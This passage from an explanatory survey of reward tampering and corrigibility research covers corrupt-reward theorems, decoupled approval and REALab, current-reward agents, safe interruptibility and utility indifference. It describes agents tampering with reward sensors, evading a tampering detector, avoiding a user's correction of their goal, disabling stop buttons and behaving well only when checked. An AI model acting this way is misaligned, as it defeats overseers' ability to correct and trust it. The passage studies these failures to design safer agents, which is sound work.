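Its worst-case regret, $\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t)$, is the largest regret that it has in any world in the class.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that $\mathcal{M}$ contains every intended reward function combined with every corruption function. Then for every policy $\pi$, starting state and time $t$,

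$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi', t).$$

In other words, the best possible agent can at most halve the worst-case regret of the worst possible agent.

An agent whose reward signal may be corrupt may be unable to guarantee a smaller loss than it would get by choosing at random. Suppose a robot can spend each step either in the shower or in the kitchen baking cakes, and observes a reward of 1 in both places. In world A, showering is worth 0 and baking is worth 1, so the shower reading is corrupt. In world B, showering is worth 1 and baking is worth 0, so the kitchen reading is corrupt. The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a fraction $x$ of its time in the shower, it loses $x$ per step in world A and $1-x$ per step in world B, so it must lose at least ½ per step in one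 of them. A robot that chooses by tossing a coin loses ½ per step on average in each world, which is half the loss of the worst policy for that world.

The general proof pairs every world $\mu$ with a mirror world $\mu^-$. The intended reward in the mirror world is $1 - R^*(s)$, and its corruption function, $C^-_s(r) = C_s(1-r)$, hides the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, and its intended rewards in the two always add up to 1 per step, or $t$ in total. Let $M_\mu$ and $m_\mu$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can expect in $\mu$. The highest total in the mirror world is then $t - m_\mu$, so the average of the agent's two regrets is

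$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[M_\mu - G_t(\mu,\pi) + (t - m_\mu) - G_t(\mu^-,\pi)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_\mu - m_\mu).$$

The larger regret is at least the average of the two, and $M_\mu - m_\mu$ is the regret of the worst policy in $\mu$. Applying this to the world where this difference is largest gives the theorem.

The result is not very surprising, because unrestricted corruption removes any connection between observed and intended reward. It is useful because it shows that every positive result about learning from a corruptible reward must assume something about the corruption. The difficulty resembles the one with the camera and the display, since in both cases the agent sees only the number it receives.

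### Why a prior is not enough

Everitt and colleagues propose a limit on corruption. The designers may know that some states are safe from corruption, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the intended reward, but the shower and lagoon examples violate this because their readings are completely wrong.

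A learner that gets only ordinary reward can still do badly when the number of corrupt states is limited. This is true even if the agent can reach every state and stay there as long as it likes, and high rewards are common (for example, at least half of the risky states have an intended reward of ½ or more). With $n$ risky states, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a long-run regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, which approaches the maximum of 1 as $n$ grows. The same is true of a Bayesian agent that uses reward only as evidence. This agent starts with a prior over possible worlds, updates it on what it observes, and maximizes expected intended reward.

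Consider a robot with four rooms to choose from, at most two of them corrupt:

| | Hall | Study | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Intended reward, if every reading is right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Intended reward, if hall and shower are corrupt | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Intended reward, if hall and kitchen are corrupt | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

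If the robot's prior favours high readings, it settles in the shower and may lose 0.75 per step. If the prior treats a reading of 1 as suspect, the robot may settle in the kitchen instead, but in the last world this also loses 0.75 per step. The same is true of any other room the prior favours. The robot learns nothing more by revisiting the rooms, because each room always gives the same reading. With 100 rooms, the loss can reach 0.99 per step.

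This is a worst-case result. Averaged over its own prior, the Bayesian agent does as well as any agent could, so designers who knew which faults were likely could build a good agent. The worst case still deserves attention because inflated readings attract the agent to corrupted states, so corruption and the agent's preferences are not independent.

An experiment in the same paper illustrates this attraction. On a grid of 25 tiles, one goal tile was worth 0.9, one corrupt tile was worth 0 but gave a reading of 1, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and an intended reward of less than 0.01. A quantilizing agent reduces the damage without new information by choosing at random among states with high readings, and the other remedy is to give the agent better information.

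### Checking a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if a corrupt state shows too high a reward, the agent has no other reading to check it against. Under decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ can receive a reading $\hat R_s(s')$ about some other state $s'$. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask a person how good it would be to stand in the shower. If the fault lies in the robot's sensors, whether the answer is corrupt depends on where the robot is when it gets the answer, not on which state the answer is about.

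In a variant of the four-room example, the robot knows that at most one room is corrupt. The corrupt room is in fact the shower, which has an intended reward of 0.25, but any information the robot receives there comes out as 1.

| Where the robot is | Reading about the hall | About the study | About the kitchen | About the shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Study | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
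| Kitchen | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A standard agent sees only the diagonal of this table (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). Any one of these readings could be wrong, and the agent cannot tell which. An agent with decoupled feedback sees the whole last column. To believe that the shower is worth 1, it would have to suppose that the hall, study and kitchen are all corrupt, but at most one state can be. It therefore concludes that the shower is worth 0.25 and goes to the kitchen, where it gets an intended reward of 0.75 per step.

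If the robot could ask about the shower only from the kitchen and from the shower itself, it would have one reading of 0.25 and one of 1, and either might be corrupt. A reading from a third room would show which is correct. In general, the agent can learn the intended reward of a state if it can observe that state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, at most $q$ readings are wrong, so at least $q+1$ are right, and the right ones all agree. Without a state known to be safe, the agent therefore needs readings from three states if one may be corrupt, and from 21 if ten may be.

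Everitt and colleagues prove that when every state meets this condition, an agent can learn the entire intended reward function in finite expected time, and the Bayesian agent's regret per step falls to zero in the long run. The agent reasons as before, but it now has evidence that can expose a corrupt state.

The bound on the learning time is very loose. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and an expected journey of at most $D$ steps between any two states, it is

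$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3.$$

This gives 4,096 steps for four rooms, four actions and one-step journeys, and about $4 \times 10^{19}$ steps for 100 states, four actions and ten-step journeys. An agent that planned its route would learn much faster than the randomly moving agent used in the proof, but the theorem shows only that learning is possible in principle.

Some sources of feedback satisfy the condition more easily than others. A supervisor in the laboratory can evaluate any situation from a safe state. Stories can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear them in many places. Watching a person act helps less, because the person's choices mainly give information about states within easy reach. Everitt and colleagues construct a two-state example in which an agent of this kind misreads a person's action in one state and stays there permanently, incurring the maximum regret.

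The vote between states works only if most of them are independent of the fault. If the robot asks the same person in every room, and it has already persuaded that person that showering is wonderful, the corruption affects every reading about the shower and the majority vote is wrong. The theorem also assumes that the corruption function stays fixed and that the agent always knows which state it is in. An agent that builds a delusion box around itself breaks both assumptions, and the paper leaves that case open.

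### Asking about one action while taking another

An agent in a large environment cannot visit every state to collect opinions. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore applies decoupling to actions. In each state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks its supervisor about the other, $k$. The supervisor replies with an approval score $\delta(s,k)$, a judgement of $k$ that includes its later consequences, so the agent can maximize approval one step at a time without adding up future scores.

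If a supervisor scored every proposed action before the agent carried it out, the action could not corrupt its own score, but the agent would have to wait at every step. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait, because the action that might corrupt the score is chosen independently of the action being scored.

The guarantee requires a particular kind of corruption. The agent's action leads to a new state $s'$, and this state adds some amount $c_{s'}$ to whatever score arrives:

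$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}.$$

The amount added to a score may depend on what the agent did, but not on what it asked about. A button that adds 10 points to the next score would be an example.

Suppose the agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or press the button, which has an approval of 0. It currently does each half of the time.

| Action being scored | Average score if the agent asks about the action it takes | Average score if it asks about an independent action |
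|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Press the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

An ordinary approval learner finds that pressing the button scores 9 points more than working. Under decoupled approval, the agent has pressed the button in half of the cases whichever action it asks about, so the button raises the average score of both actions by 5 points and working keeps its true advantage of 1 point. If the button added a million points instead, the advantage would still be 1 point, but the scores would be much noisier.

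The same cancellation works for policy-gradient methods. For a network with settings $\theta$, the expected adjustment is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k|s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k|s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k|s)].$$

The last term splits into a product because $k$ and $a$ are independent and $c_{s'}$ depends only on $a$. Its second factor is

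$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k|s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k|s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k|s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The corruption therefore disappears from the average adjustment. If the agent asked about the action it took, $k$ would equal $a$, the term would not split, and training would strengthen any action that inflated the score. Decoupling does not require the supervisor to recognize tampering. It also does not penalize tampering, so an agent may still tamper by accident.

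Uesato and colleagues found that a version of Q-learning could still learn to tamper even when it drew the action it took and the action it asked about separately. The two draws are independent at any given moment, but both come from a policy that changes during training. When the policy makes tampering more likely, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so inflated scores become associated with questions about tampering. Giving more weight to answers about actions that the agent rarely asks about corrects this. In a two-action test with 100 runs of each version, the corrected algorithm favoured the intended action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. Without the correction this happened in 15% of runs, and without decoupling in none. A designer who only looked for an arrow from the question to the corruption would miss the problem, because this example has no such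 arrow.

### The REALab experiments

DeepMind researchers built *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulated 3D world, to test whether neural-network agents behave as this theory predicts. It lacks the secure reward channel that simulators normally provide. All feedback passes through pairs of blocks in the agent's world, and the distance between the two blocks in a pair stores a number. The agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block of a pair corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading from then on.

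In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The best strategy is to collect the small apples, stand on a sensor that opens the door, and then take the large apple. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed from the number written to them by more than 10.

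| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
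| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% measures accidental contact. Decoupled policy gradient matched that figure. But most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval and short-sightedness rather than decoupling. An agent that maximized approval of its own actions collected apples as intended until its route took it past a block, and then picked the block up. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering but made little difference to the policy-gradient agent's return, which rose from 13.4 to 13.7 in averages over two training runs.

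The detector caught every episode in which a standard agent, trained without it, tampered. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to shift the two blocks alternately by small amounts, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

The advantage of decoupling depends on the task and the supervisor. On a second task, where the simulated supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering, approval agents tampered in 1% of episodes without decoupling and in 1% to 3% with it. In a separate test on 1,000 randomly generated decision processes, with a supervisor that ignored tampering, policy gradient reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return in every process with decoupling, but in only 35% of them without it.

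Later experiments have mostly tested related ideas. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan. In one variant, a frozen model made the decision from the rewritten text, and the result served as approval for the rewriting. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the hints. The approval concerned the action actually taken, so the result does not contradict the theorem, but it does suggest that a supervisor should judge beforehand whether an action looks sensible rather than score its outcome. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returns to sensor tampering in a gridworld, but it varies the planning horizon and the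 source of approval and does not test independent questions.

### What decoupling costs and where it fails

Both forms of decoupling need more feedback than ordinary training. Cross-checking takes at least three readings per state instead of one, unless a safe observer is available. In decoupled approval, the supervisor answers questions about actions that the agent may not take. The REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps with a neural network as the supervisor, and no person could answer that many questions. Other approval-based methods have needed far less feedback. Uesato and colleagues cite work in which agents learned the Atari game Bowling from under 15 minutes of human feedback.

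The supervisor's job also becomes harder, because scoring an action the agent has not yet taken requires predicting the outcome instead of observing it. The proofs assume that these predictions are accurate. They were roughly accurate in the experiments, because the network that supplied approval had trained on the same task with access to the true rewards. A human supervisor lacks this advantage on a task that people do not already know how to do well, and the agent will not learn to prefer a good action that its supervisor does not recognize as good.

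The assumption about corruption is the most serious limitation. Adding the same amount to every score is harmless, but an agent that can corrupt all feedback at once may instead replace every score with a constant, and it then stops learning because the scores contain no information. It may also reverse the supervisor's preferences and learn to do the opposite of what the designers want.

An action may also raise only the scores of questions about itself, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. Suppose that pressing the button in the earlier example adds 10 points only to questions about the button, and that the agent presses it with probability $p$. On average, questions about working then score 1 and questions about pressing the button score $10p$, so training favours working if $p$ is below 10% and pressing the button if it is above. Uesato and colleagues suspect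 that decoupling may often still work in such cases if the agent rarely tampers at first, but they have no proof. A low starting probability offers much less protection if the button's effect is permanent, because a single press inflates every later answer about the button.

Finally, the guarantee covers the direction in which training pushes a policy, not what the trained network will do in a new situation. For example, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* warns that a model that grades itself and understands its situation might inflate its grades even if they have no effect on reward, perhaps to influence whether its developers deploy it.

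## Judging the future by the present reward function

Decoupled feedback protects the information that an agent learns from. But an agent that plans ahead may also foresee that a different reward function would give it more reward, and act to bring about that change. Current-reward optimization removes this motive by having the agent compare plans using its present reward function.

Suppose the agent is at step $k$ and imagines the states it might reach at later steps $t$. A standard agent scores each imagined state by the rule that will be in force at that time. A current-reward agent scores them all by the rule in force now:

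$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Suppose an agent that is rewarded for winning chess games finds a bug that lets it install a rule that always gives a reward of 1. Under the sum on the left, installing the new rule is the best action. Under the sum on the right, it is a bad action, because the agent's future self would have no reason to win at chess and the present rule rewards only wins. The agent cannot change the present rule, $\Theta_k$, because it is already in place when the agent acts.

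### From self-rewriting programs to a theorem

Everitt and colleagues think the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. The proof uses the present utility function, so the program can adopt a new utility function only if doing so leads to higher utility as measured by the old one. The program must also forgo any improvement it cannot prove useful.

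*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent of this general kind will not modify itself if it makes only changes that strictly increase its expected utility. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops that condition. In its model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function or policy it will have at the next step. The paper compares three ways of valuing the future.

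| Agent | Which utility function scores the future | Whose choices the agent expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at the time | Its present self's or its future self's | Adopts a goal that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self's | Does not care whether it modifies itself |
| Realistic | The present one | Its future self's, under whatever goal it then has | Makes only harmless modifications |

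The hedonistic agent can give itself a utility of 1 at every step. With a discount factor $\gamma$, this is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest value any plan can have. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to a plan whether or not the plan includes a self-modification, so it might damage itself by accident.

The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers adopting a policy that would act worse, by the agent's present utility function, in some situation that might come up next. Its forecast includes this loss, so the agent scores the new policy below the old one and doesn't adopt it. Each successor therefore acts as well as the original agent would have, at least in the situations that arise.

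This theorem assumes that the agent knows what its modifications would do, and it uses the initial utility function as the standard of good performance. If that function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix it. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. The theorem doesn't cover input tampering, so the chess agent might still alter the program that reports who won.

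### Two ways to plan around a changing rule

A current-reward agent pursues a new objective whenever somebody updates its rule. In the gridworld, it might carry rocks into the goal area and later carry them out again to make room for diamonds. Behaviour that contradicts itself in this way is time-inconsistent. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways for an agent to deal with it:

- A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts that its later actions will serve the later rules. This is the realistic agent under another name.
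- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions by the present rule. It plans like the ignorant agent.

Their causal influence diagrams compare the two objectives over an episode of three time steps, in which the agent acts at steps 1 and 2. In both diagrams, the first action, $A_1$, can affect reward through the state of the world, as the designers intend. It changes $S_2$, which determines $R_2$ and also influences $S_3$, on which $R_3$ depends. The standard objective also has the tampering path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. Current-reward optimization removes this path by making $R_2$ depend on $\Theta_1$ instead of $\Theta_2$.

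In the TI-considering diagram, one path through the next rule remains:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The agent's first action affects the next rule, $\Theta_2$, which determines what the agent aims for with its second action. The second action affects the final state, which the agent scores by its original rule. The agent can therefore use $\Theta_2$ only to steer its own later choice, and it does this best by making sure that choice scores well under the original rule. It would accept a new rule that doubled every reward, since the same actions would remain optimal, but it has a reason to prevent any update that would change its behaviour.

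The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals for this reason. His argument assumes that the system considers how a changed goal would affect its later actions. A TI-ignoring agent instead plans $A_2$ by the original rule and assumes that it will not look at $\Theta_2$, which removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$. No path then leads from $\Theta_2$ to any reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to change the rule, protect it or prevent its correction. The final state in this diagram is hypothetical because it is the state that would result if the agent kept its present goal.

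### What the missing arrows assume

These conclusions depend on three assumptions about the reward rule.

The rule must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if people or other programs can read the rule. For example, an agent that negotiates with other programs might rewrite its rule to convince them that it will cooperate. Both kinds of agent have this problem.

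The rule must also be state-based, meaning that it may score states of the world but not which rule is installed later. If designers who want a reliable product give the agent a point for every day nobody has to correct the rule, either kind of agent has a direct reason to prevent corrections.

A TI-considering agent also needs the rule to be uninformative about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with the rule to learn something useful from the user's reaction. For example, a user who knows that a machine is about to fail might respond differently from one who does not. A TI-ignoring agent does not need this assumption because it does not expect to look at later rules.

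Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions often will not fully hold, and suggest judging case by case how much the violations matter.

### When the agent is part of the world

Privacy is hard to guarantee for an agent whose reward rule is stored on a physical computer. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a broader version of the same separation. AIXI, the idealized learner on which the delusion-box argument was based, relates to the world as a player does to a video game, assuming that nothing in the game can overwrite its policy. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if this were true, although it need not believe it.

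Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, that gives up the separation and treats its own actions and the world's responses as the output of a single unknown process. They consider an almost trivial world in which action 1 always earns a reward of 1 and action 0 always earns 0. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct sequence of rewards falls towards zero, while for ordinary AIXI it stays above a fixed positive value. Joint AIXI goes wrong because it also treats its own actions as evidence about the process behind the rewards, so an unhelpful sequence of actions can mislead it.

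Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because the interaction might end. Rescaling them to add up to 1 ensures that the agent learns to predict any deterministic computable world, whatever actions it takes. Whether this works for worlds with randomness is an open problem.

The negative result shows that guarantees proved for an agent outside its world may not hold when the agent is part of that world. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, however. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence of actions itself, so the proof does not show that it would behave badly in practice.

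Other models avoid some of these difficulties. "Reflective AIXI" can reason about environments as complex as itself, but it requires unlimited computation, and it is unclear how it would handle improvements to its own code. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy, but it still assumes that the agent and the environment are independent. A third model treats the agent as just a set of bits in the computation that runs the universe. This completely removes the separation between agent and environment, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

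This matters for TI-ignoring agents because an agent that learns to predict its own behaviour may notice that it acts differently after each correction. It would then know everything it needs to plan like a TI-considering agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that an agent could, without contradiction, have this knowledge and still plan as if its policy will never change. But the designers would have to make it plan that way, because they could no longer rely on its ignorance.

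### Both agents among the rocks and diamonds

The rocks-and-diamonds world starts with the wrong rule, which gives −1 for the diamond and +1 for each rock. In Everitt and colleagues' layout, the user stands directly below the agent and a wall blocks the way to the right, so walking around the user takes two extra steps.

Suppose that an episode lasts 100 steps. The agent needs 20 steps to bring in the objects it wants if it passes the user, or 22 if it walks around, and it earns nothing until then. The two agents forecast the following returns by the initial rule:

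| Plan | TI-considering forecast | TI-ignoring forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the user | −1 × 80 = −80 | 2 × 80 = 160 |
| Walk around the user | 2 × 78 = 156 | 2 × 78 = 156 |

The TI-considering agent predicts that the user will correct the rule and that its future self will then bring in the diamond, so it walks around the user to avoid the correction. The TI-ignoring agent expects to collect rocks either way, so it takes the shorter route past the user. The user corrects the rule as the agent passes, and from then on the agent works to bring in the diamond.

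For comparison, suppose that a standard agent needs 30 steps to walk around the user, flip the diamond switch and bring in all three objects. The returns are:

| Agent | Observed return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 × 70 = 210 | −1 × 70 = −70 |
| TI-considering | 2 × 78 = 156 | −2 × 78 = −156 |
| TI-ignoring | 1 × 80 = 80 | 1 × 80 = 80 |

Like the rule-guarding agent described earlier, the TI-considering agent does worse than the standard agent by intended reward.

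The result changes if the initial rule is correct. Suppose the rule already rewards the diamond and penalizes rocks, and a shortcut to the diamond saves two steps but crosses the diamond switch. The TI-ignoring agent forecasts 80 for the shortcut and 78 for the longer route, so it takes the shortcut and flips the switch. The new rule penalizes the diamond as well as rocks, so the agent moves nothing and earns 0. A TI-considering agent foresees this, takes the longer route and earns 78.

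### Interruptions and ordinary learning algorithms

A similar choice arises when a supervisor overrides an agent's actions instead of its reward rule. If a robot loses reward whenever someone presses its stop button, it may learn to disable the button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a kill switch is easy to install, but that it is hard to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

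Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act in the way that would be best if it were never interrupted. They prove that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa, another standard algorithm, needs only a small change to have it. The idea of TI-ignoring planning comes from this work.

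Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions before they take effect, including physical damage to the agent. The outcome depends on how an algorithm values the next state. After receiving reward $R$ and arriving in state $s'$, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

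Q-learning's update uses the maximum value over next actions, which assumes that the agent will take its best action even if a supervisor always prevents it, so Q-learning never learns that some states lead to interruptions. Empirical Sarsa, as Langlois and Everitt call it, uses the action that actually took place, so a likely interruption lowers the value of the states before it. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, before any override, and in the long run it behaves like Q-learning. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward, so they take every kind of override into account.

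One of their experiments shows how much this can matter. An agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and a random 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the task, for a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy. The payoffs imply these average rewards:

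| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by producing a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward are preferable, because the supervisor catches them every time and can see that the reward needs fixing.

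An algorithm that ignores legitimate overrides of its actions also ignores harmful changes to them. This drawback appeared in two further gridworlds. One was the off-switch world described earlier. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

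Designers can sometimes get both results right. If the training data record the move the drunk agent intended instead of the one it made, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. The designers have to know in advance which changes to treat this way. The method also requires that the change depend only on the agent's choice probabilities in its current state.

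The convergence proofs for these algorithms cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action and try every combination infinitely often. An override may prevent an agent from ever trying some actions, and then the proofs don't apply. The connection to current-reward agents is also loose, because a supervisor replaces individual actions, while a new reward rule changes what the agent aims at from then on. Everitt and colleagues say only that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering.

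### What current-reward optimization gives up

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but does not prepare for them. Suppose that in the 100-step episode the user corrects the rule at step 60, regardless of where the agent is. By then the agent has had two rocks in the goal area for 40 steps, for an intended return of −80. It takes another 20 steps to replace them with the diamond, during which the agent loses another 40 points. The diamond then earns 20 points before the episode ends, for a total of −100. If the agent had waited for the correction and then fetched the diamond, it would have scored 20.

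The loss would be larger if the early work could not be undone. An agent that expects its goal to change can plan for several possible goals, so it may be more careful about side effects. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to take this care, even when it could easily predict the update. A TI-considering agent can predict the update, but uses the prediction to avoid it. The next section covers compensatory rewards and corrigible goals, which are meant to change how an agent values a correction.

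Neither kind of current-reward agent has a reason to find out whether its rule is right. The TI-ignoring agent did well in the gridworld partly because the user stood on its shortest route. If the user had stayed a few steps to one side, the agent would have walked past and collected rocks for the rest of the episode. Its intended return would have been −160, lower than that of either of the other agents.

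## Objectives that give no reason to resist a change of goal

Current-reward agents either try to avoid corrections or fail to prepare for them. Several designs instead build the correction into the objective, so that the agent loses nothing when people change its goal or switch it off.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what such an objective should achieve. They study an agent with a shutdown button, because shutdown is the simplest kind of correction. The programmers have a first attempt at a utility function for normal work, $U_N$, which may be wrong, and another function, $U_S$, which rewards the agent for shutting down. The task is to combine them into one utility function that meets five conditions:

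1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. Any agents that it builds, including modified versions of itself, also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes $U_N$.

A penalty for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button would not remove the agent's preference to stay on, so the agent would look for ways to influence the programmers that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. Soares and his co-authors think designers should not build a system that runs this search, even if they expect the search to fail.

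### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Suppose normal work is worth 100 points to the agent. If shutdown is worth 10 points, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 200 points, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down, and if it cannot reach the button, it might do something harmful so that the programmers press it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argues that this second danger is not so serious. An agent that wants to be shut down and can reach its own button will press it, so if it ever escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people.

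Making shutdown worth 100 points would remove both incentives, but only until the value of normal work changed. Utility indifference keeps the values of shutdown and normal work equal by recalculating the compensation. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with an AI watched by a person holding a detonator. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to the detonation.

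In the version that Soares and his co-authors analyse, the agent takes an action $a_1$, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a final action $a_2$. Its utility is $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if somebody does, where

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1].$$

The first term pays the agent what it would have expected from normal work, and the second cancels whatever it expects from shutdown. For any first action, the agent therefore expects the same utility with or without a press:

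$$\mathbb{E}[U; a_1] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1].$$

Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can no longer change $f(a_1)$, so it maximizes $U_S$ and shuts down. Before that, it will not give up any $U_N$ just to make a press more or less likely.

Unfortunately, the agent will not give up any $U_N$ to keep the shutdown mechanism working either. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery, and software that obeys the shutdown button takes slightly longer to write:

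| | Software that obeys the button | Software that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of normal work | 99 | 100 |
| Utility of shutdown, $U_S$ | 10 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, $f$ | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button, because the compensation grows to cover all the damage. This violates the fourth condition. Soares and his co-authors consider this hard to fix, because compensating the agent for its losses in a shutdown is central to the method. It is also unclear how much $U_N$ an agent should give up to preserve the button. An agent that put preserving it above everything else might use all its resources to check that it could still shut down.

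The agent can also exploit the condition "no press" in the formula. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. In a more serious case, an agent that could not reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every low-scoring result, so that people would shut it down.

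Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a case in which this trick is impossible in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. If an agent gets a constant reward whenever some event happens, and cannot influence the probability of the event, it behaves exactly as if the event could never happen. The arm breaks the second requirement by making the press depend on what the agent built. Even when the requirement holds, the agent will accept a bet against the event at any odds. If the event is its own shutdown, the agent has no reason to leave its work in a safe state in case someone stops it.

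### Compensation for a new goal

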